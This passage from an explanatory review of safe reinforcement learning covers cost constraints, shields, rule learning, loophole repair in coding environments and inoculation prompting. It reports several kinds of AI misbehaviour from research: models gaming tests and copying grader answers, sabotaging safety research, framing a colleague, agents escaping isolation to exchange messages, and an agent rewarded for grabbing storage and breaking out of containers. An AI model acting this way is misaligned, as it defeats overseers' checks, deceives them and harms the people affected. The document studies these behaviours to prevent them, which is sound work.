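where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the threshold.

A common way to train under such a limit uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on each unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the total cost per episode.
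2. Set λ to max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d)).
3. Replace each reward with reward − λ × cost.
4. Update the policy using the adjusted rewards, then start again.

If the cost limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × (40 − 25) = 0.75. Suppose λ starts at zero and the agent knows a shortcut that earns 10 points of reward and adds 8 units of cost.

| Round | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ | Adjusted value of the shortcut |
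|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +0.75 | 0.75 | +4 |
| 2 | 40 | +0.75 | 1.50 | −2 |
| 3 | 15 | −0.50 | 1.00 | +2 |
| 4 | 35 | +0.50 | 1.50 | −2 |

In round 2 the shortcut no longer increases the agent's net reward, so the agent gives it up and the average cost falls. The penalty weight then falls too, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile again. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that such swings cause violations during training. They reduced the swings by adding terms for the current excess over the limit and for how fast the cost is changing to the standard update, which responds to the accumulated excess.

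*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty becomes active only after the average cost has passed the limit, and that delayed cost estimates can make it lag further behind the policy.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, imposes the limit on each update instead. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CPO searches for the change that most improves predicted reward while keeping predicted cost under the limit and the new policy close to the old one. Because the predictions are approximate, the policy can still exceed the limit.

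### Disasters that an average conceals

A hundred episodes meet a limit of 25 on average cost whether each has a cost of 25 or 99 are harmless and one has a cost of 2,500. The average is the same in both cases, so λ does not change.

Training handles rare disasters badly even when the limit is lower. If one episode in 100 is disastrous, a batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. Training then measures no harm and reduces the penalty for it, even though the agent was only lucky.

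*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) showed a milder version of the problem in a simulated double pendulum. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier met the cost limit on average, but they kept costs low from some starting positions and pursued the task at high cost from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent trained with no limit.

To make the limit hold in every episode, Sootla and colleagues gave the agent a safety budget and included the remaining budget in the state the agent observes. If the budget is 40 and the first two steps use 10 and 5, the agent sees that 25 remains and can become more careful. Once the budget runs out, a large fixed penalty replaces the task cost at each step. They proved that if the penalty were infinite, any optimal policy with a finite total cost would stay within the budget with probability one.

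A program can't use an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues used 200 in the double pendulum, where ordinary penalties lie between 0 and 1 per step. Raising it to 10,000 produced more outlying episodes, which they attributed to numerical problems. The method kept every test episode of a simpler pendulum within budget, but a few episodes in a more complicated robot environment still exceeded it. The method also does not prevent violations during training, while the agent is still learning what the penalty applies to.

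### Results for robots and language models

Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained methods with PPO, a widely used training method that ignores costs, on 26 simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In six of the tasks, a robot earns reward by moving quickly but must obey a speed limit. On these six, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag) reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with plain PPO.

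According to the paper's text, every constrained method averaged within the limit on the speed tasks, but its results table shows four exceptions among 48 entries, the worst at 2.38 times the limit. On the 20 navigation tasks, which have more randomness, PPO-Lag exceeded the limit on 6 and CPO on 12. In the selection below, rewards are percentages of PPO's reward and costs are multiples of the limit.

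| Task | PPO cost | PPO-Lag reward | PPO-Lag cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running under a speed limit | 36.77 | 44% | 0.00 | 40% | 0.23 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 1.93 | 47% | 1.50 | 78% | 1.10 |
| Four-legged robot, reaching goals | 2.28 | 5% | 0.00 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 16.09 | 1% | 0.47 | 8% | 1.75 |

The four-legged robot trained with PPO-Lag incurred no cost but achieved very little, much like the parked delivery robot, so a low cost is only informative alongside the reward.

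A limit of 25 is also far from a prohibition. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit to zero on a similar benchmark, Lagrangian methods became unstable and failed to earn a reasonable reward. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) found that such methods tended to earn good rewards but accumulated large violations during training, and *SteinGate* (2026) reports Lagrangian agents that kept exceeding the limit. Each paper promotes a rival method, so the baselines may not show Lagrangian training at its best, but the results are consistent with those of Ji and colleagues.

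Developers can train language models under the same kind of limit. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, both from people's comparisons of answers. It then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harmfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this objective to a 70-million-parameter language model, using two 7-billion-parameter models to score its answers. For each batch, the program adjusts the multiplier on harmfulness, subtracts the multiplied harmfulness score from the helpfulness score, and makes one PPO update.

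A developer would prefer every possible answer to stay under the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers limit the average instead. Suppose a score above zero means an answer is harmful, and the limit on the average is zero. If 90 answers score −1 and 10 score +8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a newer method, RAD, whose constraint compares distributions rather than averages.

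*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a margin for error by training models under a pessimistic version of the limit. It applies this to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, then runs the kind of safety test covered in the section on screening. The paper reports that this produces safe models with high probability. But the harmfulness scores come from a learned model, so the constraint limits only a proxy for harm, with the weaknesses already described.

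### Blocking actions before they happen

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect. It can remove forbidden actions from the agent's options or replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning in 2018. A correct shield prevents violations from the first step of training, unlike a limit on average cost.

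The shield needs a model of the world, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make a violation unavoidable. A robot moving at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 3 metres away, it can no longer avoid a collision, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

A program can determine when the shield must block an action by working backwards from the forbidden states. It marks every forbidden state, then marks every state from which all available actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until there are no more to mark. During training, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. The model of the environment has to include every state that an action might lead to, but it can leave out the rewards.

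The shield's guarantee holds only if its model is accurate. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, it needs 8 metres to stop, and a shield that assumes 4 will let it crash. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI placed each of about 1,200 agents in an isolated environment. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that the agents found an internal package registry they could all reach, and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Isolation is a cruder safeguard than a shield, but it failed for a similar reason. The real system contained a route between the agents that the isolation did not cover.

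In an unpredictable environment, almost any action carries some risk, so a strict shield might permit nothing. A probabilistic shield accepts a small chance of violation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a shielded version of PPO with CPO and PPO-Lag, averaging over three runs. In two simple environments with a cost limit of 0.5, CPO reached roughly the best permitted policy but much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lag did not reach it in either environment. In four other environments, neither CPO nor PPO-Lag settled within a million steps. Part of the shielded agent's advantage presumably comes from information the shield supplies, which the other methods have to learn from their mistakes.

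A shield can also leave the agent's own tendencies unchanged. If a blocked action never earns a negative reward, training does not directly discourage the agent from choosing it, and the behaviour may appear once someone removes the shield. The designer can reduce this risk by penalising each blocked attempt. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) cites a related argument from the philosopher Peter Railton that an ethical add-on is easy to remove without reducing a system's other abilities, whereas ethical reasoning that develops together with those abilities may be harder to remove.

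### When to forbid and when to teach

These methods all assume that someone can write the rule. Tennant and colleagues see advantages in explicit rules, which regulators can inspect and enforce. But a rule such as "do not harm a human being" requires a definition of harm that works in every environment, and nobody has one. Conflicting rules can also paralyse an agent. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot stands still because moving in either direction would risk breaking one of its laws, and its inaction endangers its human colleagues.

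Brennan and colleagues use a model, published in November 2026, to ask when selection favours obeying a rule and when the designer should build the rule in. A lineage in the model consists of copies of one agent, which all face the same situation in each generation. Each copy either completes its task or obeys a rule that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant asked for a sensitive document can send it or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of offspring, and the others leave none.

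Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A copy has the best chance of reward, 80%, if it always does the task. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The table shows how much a lineage grows over five generations if the environment rewards the task in four and conduct in one, and each successful copy leaves two offspring.

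| Share of copies doing the task | Chance of reward per copy | Size after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.30 times the original |
| 80% | 68% | 2.62 times the original |
| 50% | 50% | unchanged |

If p is how often the environment rewards the task, f is the share of copies that do it, and m is the number of offspring per successful copy, the long-run growth rate is

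log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest when f equals p, which here means that 80% of its copies do the task, although each copy earns a reward only 68% of the time. Selection keeps some rule-breakers as long as the environment sometimes rewards them, and favours complete obedience only if it never does. In a sandbox, where the scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, p is 1, so selection favours agents that always do the task.

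#### Weights that high stakes can overcome

A designer might instead fix the trade-off in advance. In the model, a fixed linear policy does the task with probability

σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

where u_T and u_C are the stakes of the task and of the rule, the θs are their weights, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Brennan and colleagues tested this policy in a simulated environment with 144 situations, in 60 of which humans never reward the task. The best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct.

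Suppose a rule has stakes of 2.5 and humans never want the agent to break it. With those weights, the agent breaks it about 0.5% of the time when the task's stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and over 99% when they are 6. If a request is urgent enough, an assistant will almost always share a document that it should never share. Setting the task's weight to zero removes this effect, but the agent then does the task at most half the time, even where humans nearly always want it done.

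The third policy learns separately in each situation. After n encounters, k of which rewarded the task, it does the task with probability (α + k) / (α + β + n). The designer's starting assumption is expressed as imaginary earlier encounters, α that rewarded the task and β that rewarded conduct. With both set to 1, the agent breaks a rule less than 1% of the time after 139 encounters in which humans never rewarded the violation, however high the task's stakes. After 20,000 generations, its lineage grew about 0.5% more slowly per generation than the best possible one, compared with 7% for the fixed weights. It overtook the fixed weights after about 1,260 generations.

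#### How later training undoes the lesson

Brennan and colleagues use the term "socialisation" for this learning from human rewards, and further training can undo it. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and humans rewarded it for its conduct every time. Its developers then train it in a sandbox, where it earns rewards for the task in every encounter. After 100 sandbox encounters, half the copies of the agent break the rule.

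Violations appear long before reversal. If an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, the chance of having seen a violation passes 50% after 12 encounters. At that point about 11% of copies are breaking the rule, so most still look well behaved. With 1,000 encounters of human training, reversal takes 1,000 sandbox encounters, but the first violation becomes likely after 37. An agent that updates a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, and so gradually forgets old ones, reverses within 7 sandbox encounters however long its human training lasted.

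Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. One network predicted which action humans would reward and kept retraining on its whole history as it learned. It broke the rules 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Versions trained on only the newest observation broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation.

#### The price of a mistaken prohibition

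To compare learning with prohibition, Brennan and colleagues kept α at 1 and increased β, which makes the agent more reluctant to break the rule. A prohibition is the limit in which β is infinite. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. The expected violations are for one monitored copy, and the other columns are for a deployment of 100 copies. If the rule is right, humans never reward breaking it, and the table gives the chance of avoiding every violation. If the rule is wrong, humans reward breaking it 5% of the time, and a deployment dies out if none of its copies breaks the rule when doing so would be rewarded.

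| Strength of starting assumption (β) | Rule right: expected violations | Rule right: chance of no violation | Rule wrong: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | below 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

Prohibition is better when the designer is sure of the rule, especially if a single violation could end the deployment. Later sandbox training also can't weaken a prohibition. Learning is better when the designer is unsure or human judgements may change, provided an occasional violation is tolerable. If the designer is unsure and one violation is fatal, no policy in the model is certain to survive. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two situation by situation.

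The danger of a mistaken prohibition depends heavily on the assumption that a copy leaves no offspring if it refuses a task that humans wanted done. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues suppose instead that such a copy keeps half its offspring, while a copy that breaks a rule still loses them all. Always refusing then gives the fastest growth if humans reward the task at most half the time. Few customers would abandon every copy of an assistant because it refused one request, so the main model probably makes prohibition look riskier than it usually is.

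Matching f to p also depends on every copy facing the same verdict. In the 80/20 example, if the copies share a verdict only half the time and otherwise face independent ones, the best share of copies doing the task rises from 80% to 88%. If the verdicts are fully independent, it rises to 100%, so no copies obey.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and several others. Their criticism of fixed weights applies to one simple formula, not to every single-number score. The agent in their model always recognises its situation, sees accurately what humans rewarded and cannot manipulate its evaluators. It also has just two options, so it cannot ask for clarification or defer to a person, which would often be sensible when a rule is doubtful. Human rewards need not reflect what people ought to value. Brennan and colleagues used small networks in their experiments and have only proposed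 a test on language models.

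## Changing the environment so that bad behaviour does not pay

Penalties and prohibitions depend on recognising bad behaviour when it happens. A designer can also keep the score the same and change the conditions under which agents earn it, so that the bad strategy no longer gives an advantage. This may involve correcting the physics in a simulator, selecting whole groups in a population, or changing the instructions that language models receive during training.

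### Closing loopholes in simulators

In the video game NERO, players evolve teams of simulated robots. Lehman and colleagues recount that robots meant to find their way around walls instead evolved a wriggling motion that carried them up the walls, because of a flaw in the game's physics. If a programmer corrects such a flaw, wriggling no longer carries robots up walls and selection stops favouring it, so the programmer doesn't need to detect or penalise it.

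The correction fixes only one flaw. Suppose the same physics also lets a robot squeeze through the corner where two walls meet, which takes longer than climbing but less time than walking around. While climbing works, robots that squeeze through score worse than the climbers and stay rare. Once climbing no longer works, they have the best scores in the population, and the designer discovers the second flaw.

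Randomising the simulator can disable loopholes that nobody has found yet. Nick Jakobi developed the idea in the 1990s for robots that evolve in simulation and then work in the real world. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found that controllers transferred best to a real robot when the simulated sensors and motors were about as noisy as the real ones. Without noise, controllers came to rely on details of the simulator, and too much noise also made them transfer worse. Jakobi later randomly varied the simulator's poorly modelled features between trials, so that a controller that depended on them would score well in some trials and badly in others.

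Varying the environment between trials discourages a trick only if the trick then fails often enough to lose points on average. Suppose a robot can wriggle up a wall only at some friction settings, gaining 50 points when the trick works and wasting 20 points' worth of time when it doesn't. If the program draws a new friction setting for each trial and the trick works in half of them, the robot still gains 15 points per trial on average. If the trick works in a quarter of them, the robot loses 2.5 points on average, and selection favours robots that don't try it.

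Tobin and colleagues brought the method to deep learning in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They trained a network only on simulated scenes, varying the textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

The designer still has to choose which features to vary, and varying the friction won't help if the flaw is in how the program detects collisions. Some tricks also work in every version of the simulator. Karl Sims's creatures, which fell over to gain speed, would presumably have done so at any friction setting, because the simulated gravity was realistic enough and falling raised their score.

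### Closing loopholes in coding tasks

For an agent that writes software, the environment is usually a copy of a software project, a description of a fault, and a set of tests that decide the reward. The loopholes are often mundane. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of organisations of cooperating agents, lists several in openly available environments. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. The developers audited their environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than closing loopholes.

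Developers can also build an agent to look for loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probed the environments and found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up had missed. The developers closed these and ran the agent again, until it found no successful exploit in any environment. This does not rule out loopholes that the agent was unable to find. *Avalon-M1* reports that a MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox, though the hack agent may not have checked that environment.

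Repairs also need checking, because a test that is too strict rejects honest work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a new test as a repair only if the known correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. The correct solution is also needed to count loopholes accurately, since three of the 14 tasks that an attacking model seemed to have exploited turned out to pass only with the correct fix.

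Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that hardening the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% in models that were no longer training, without reducing their success at the tasks. In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 instead copied the answers from a file that the grading program had left nearby. With the folder containing that file removed, o3 solved the task honestly.

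Training is a harder case because the agent keeps getting better at finding loopholes. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore repaired the environments during training. When an attempt passes the tests, a program checks how the code ran, for example whether it altered the tests or read files it should not have read. If the program finds something suspicious, the attempt keeps its reward, and a second language model proposes a repair to the environment. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task intact, makes the exploit fail, and still lets a reference solution and earlier legitimate solutions pass.

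Closing the loophole changes what the agent learns without penalising its use. The training method, GRPO, measures how many standard deviations each attempt's reward is from the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose that, of 16 attempts, two solve the task honestly, six use the loophole and eight fail, and that passing earns 1 point and failing earns 0. Before the repair, the rewards for honest solutions and hacks are both 1 standard deviation above average. Afterwards, the rewards for honest solutions are 2.6 above and those for hacks are 0.4 below. If no attempt solves the task honestly, though, every reward after the repair is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

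False alarms do less harm with this method than with a penalty. If the program flags an honest solution, the second model would have to find a repair that makes that solution fail while the reference solution still passes. No such repair exists if the tests treat all correct solutions alike, so the environment stays unchanged and the honest solution keeps its points.

Lu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 160 updates on 256 tasks, then tested it on 120 new tasks whose loopholes they had left open. The table compares repairing loopholes with applying a penalty based on the same checks.

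| Method | Hacking during training | Hacking on new tasks | New tasks solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Repairing each environment separately | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repairing similar environments together | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The checks account for most of the fall from 36.9% to 0.06%, since the penalty achieved nearly the same result. With repair, the model solved more of the new tasks than with the penalty. The 95% intervals for the penalty and the best repair method overlap (30% to 47% against 38% to 55%), although a paired comparison gives a p-value of 0.015.

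The unprotected model's hacking didn't rise sharply until update 72, so Lu and colleagues think that hardening an environment against the untrained model is bound to miss some loopholes. Their experiment is small, however, and they built the loopholes into the tasks in eight families, which makes it easy to apply a repair for one task to others in the same family. Training will also keep favouring any exploit that the checks miss, because it still earns reward.

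### Selecting relatives and groups

Agents can gain by cheating one another as well as the scorer. Whether they do depends partly on which agents the designer puts together and whether selection acts on individuals or groups.

Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition under which selection favours helping another individual at a cost to oneself:

r × b > c

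Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. Suppose a robot that signals the position of food loses 2 points to the competitors it attracts, while they gain 5. Between full siblings r is 0.5, so the helper's genes gain 2.5 points and lose 2, and signalling spreads. If the robots are unrelated, r is 0 and a robot that doesn't signal does better.

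In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved colonies of ten robots that foraged in an arena containing food and poison, which looked the same from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see, and evolution determined when it did so and how the others responded. The researchers filled each colony with either clones or unrelated robots, and bred from either the best individuals in the whole population or the best colonies.

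| Robots in a colony | Unit of selection | Signalling that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Honest |
| Clones | Individual | Honest |
| Unrelated | Colony | Honest |
| Unrelated | Individual | Deceptive |

In the honest colonies, the light gave reliable information, with some colonies signalling near food and others near poison. In the deceptive colonies, robots tended to light up away from the food and draw others towards them. These colonies foraged less well than colonies of robots that had no lights. The task was the same in all four treatments, so a designer could have prevented the deception by using clones or by selecting colonies, without changing how the robots earned points.

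Muir found a similar effect in hens (*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, 1996). Breeders usually choose the hens that lay most, but in a shared cage a hen may lay well partly because she bullies the others. Suppose four peaceful hens lay 220 eggs each, or 880 in all, while in another cage a bully lays 250 and her three victims lay 150 each, or 700 in all. A breeder who selects whole cages rather than individual hens will pick the peaceful hens over the bully.

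Muir housed hens in family groups and selected or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Such a large fall in one generation is probably partly due to other differences between the years. Stronger evidence is that, by the fourth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone and so had no cage-mates to attack them.

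Relatedness alone does not always produce good conduct. In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) simulated 200 agents foraging on a grid. Each inherited a few rules that could make it steal 25 units of another agent's health or give away a quarter of its own. The simulations covered basic agents, agents with family relations, agents with a memory, and agents with a reputation. Spronck and Berendsen define ethical behaviour as avoiding gains at society's expense and preferably making some sacrifices for society. Such behaviour evolved under particular settings of family relations and reputation.

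Group selection also has drawbacks. The designer has to test a whole group to get one score, and a robot that contributes little is copied along with the rest of a good colony. More importantly, group selection removes the advantage of cheating other members but not that of exploiting flaws in the scoring, so a colony that exploits a loophole together is as successful as one that forages well. The agents in *Avalon-M1* trained on collective rewards, but their developers still had to keep repairing the environments.

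### Permitting the hack during training

A language model that learns to exploit a loophole may also learn other bad behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents that it read during training, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. Once the model had learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and feign good behaviour for strategic reasons. When they gave it safety-research code to work on, it tried to sabotage the research 12% of the time.

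Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to wider misconduct. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower.

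#### How inoculation works

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no special prompt, the model learned both habits. When they began each training example with an instruction to always speak Spanish, then removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

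Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A small calculation shows how this could work. If the probability of hacking, p, is a logistic function of one parameter, then training on an example of a hack moves that parameter in proportion to 1 − p. For a model that would hack 2% of the time, 1 − p is 0.98. If the prompt raises that rate to 90%, 1 − p falls to 0.10, so the same example moves the parameter about a tenth as far.

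If the explanation is right, the prompts that elicit the most bad behaviour before training should work best when used in training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model hack before training, yet they still protected it from learning to hack, so the explanation cannot be complete.

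Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model was better at writing correct programs after training than before. Inoculation prompting also reduced flattery in a maths tutor, abusive replies on a discussion forum, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

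Inoculation can be sensitive to small changes in wording, though. In the maths task, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. The designer must also know in advance which bad behaviour to describe. Inoculation made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave on request, which could make them easier to misuse. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

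These experiments used fixed examples, but the effect also appears in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models hacked close to 100% of the time with the prompt and almost never after it was removed. The low rate without the prompt is encouraging, but a model that hacks nearly every training problem gets little practice at solving the problems.

#### Later tests

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that training rewarded hacking. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misalignment. Models that received an inoculation prompt also learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that had not learned to hack. Training on a version of the problems with the loopholes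 closed also prevented misalignment from spreading.

The researchers also tried to inoculate the model in advance, so that it would be safe in later training that its developers didn't control. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find and fix faults. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, so a developer who had only asked for its opinions would have thought the treatment had worked. But the model became more misaligned when it learned to hack, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

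Inoculation worked less well for researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models, which consistently hacked but were not consistently misaligned. In one test, a trading assistant can increase its own influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One trained model did so 65% of the time, while others rarely did. When the researchers compared six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment on this test and one other was highest with inoculation prompts. They ran each prompt only once, in a setting that they later found tends to produce less misalignment, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that developers should not assume inoculation will work on a new model.

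Another doubt is that experiments probably overstate the benefit of permission itself when they don't compare it with an unrelated instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a habit from appearing later, because the model learns to show the habit only when that prompt is present. Good habits can disappear in the same way. Varying the wording of the prompt brought back the good habits, but also some of the bad ones. Learning to depend on the prompt can't explain the whole benefit, though, since Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a particular programming language, protected the coding model much less than instructions to hack did.

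*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites later work which found that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The method seems best suited to loopholes that the developer has failed to close. Closing a known loophole prevents both the hacking and its spread to other bad behaviour, and lets the model practise the actual task.

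### Survival as the only score

A more radical proposal drops the designed score. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that a system trained on its own output needs a test that is external to the model, follows from its actions, and is hard for it to manipulate. They chose storage space, because an agent with more storage can keep more copies of itself. In their view, this makes optimising a proxy impossible and reward hacking unstable, since behaviour that doesn't help the agent persist will die out.

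Their experiment gave a 7-billion-parameter language model access to one of several networked containers, each holding a simulated computer system. The model wrote code to explore the system and free up space. If an attempt increased the available storage, the program kept the whole sequence of steps as training data. After collecting several thousand records, the researchers trained a new version of the model on them and repeated the process. In separate tests of one lineage, the first version captured an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run, the second 18.1 and the thirteenth 25.6.

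The model clearly got better at acquiring storage, and free space is harder to fake than a good impression on a human judge. But free space was still a score that a program measured and used to decide which behaviour to keep, so the model could exploit errors in the measurement, as with any other score. The agent's survival did not literally depend on storage either, because the researchers did the copying and retraining.

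A larger problem is that the designer usually wants something other than survival. Deleting files frees storage even when someone needs them, so the program that deleted its answer files to get a perfect score would also have done well under selection by survival. In the experiment, a run ended when the agent had taken all the space it could or had damaged the system until it was unusable. The researchers also made the agent break out into the other containers, partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn its refusal to write potentially destructive code. Selection by survival makes the score match survival, but it does so by rewarding agents for acquiring resources, one of the behaviours a designer would most want to prevent.

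## Filtering the examples and experience an agent learns from

In the storage experiment, every attempt that freed space became training data, no matter what the agent had deleted. Developers can instead use a filter, a rule that removes examples or experience before the agent learns from them. They can filter text before a language model trains on it, or filter the agent's own attempts and train only on the honest ones. They can also let the agent train on everything but restrict which parts of the network a flagged example may change.

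Giving a bad attempt a low score trains the agent against it, while dropping the attempt only keeps it out of the update. The earlier group of 16 attempts at a coding task contained two honest solutions, six hacks and eight failures. When the designer closed the loophole, the hacks scored 0.4 standard deviations below average, so training directly discouraged them. If the program drops the hacks instead, the average reward of the other ten attempts is 0.2, and the honest solutions score 2 standard deviations above it. Hacking then becomes rarer only as honest solutions become more common.

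### The arithmetic of an imperfect filter

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are bad, and a filter removes 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones. That leaves 10 bad examples and 855 good ones, so about 1.2% of the remaining data is bad. In general, if the odds are the number of bad examples for each good one,

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

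| Bad before | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Bad after | Share of discarded examples that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 10% | 99% | 5% | 0.12% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 0.11% | 85% |

Wrongly removing good examples barely affects the purity of the remaining data, but it wastes usable data, especially when bad examples are rare. A developer with plenty of data can therefore use a crude filter that catches nearly all the bad examples, even if it also discards many good ones.

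A second filter with the same error rates would cut the bad share from 1.2% to 0.12% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Two language models with similar instructions will probably miss many of the same examples, which would make the reduction smaller.

The examples that get through are also likely to be subtle. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misconduct elsewhere than obviously wrong advice did. The 1.2% that gets through a filter may therefore do at least as much harm per example as the original 10%.

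### How much bad data is too much

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a narrow set of bad examples can have broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also did not have it, on the original tests, when the user asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

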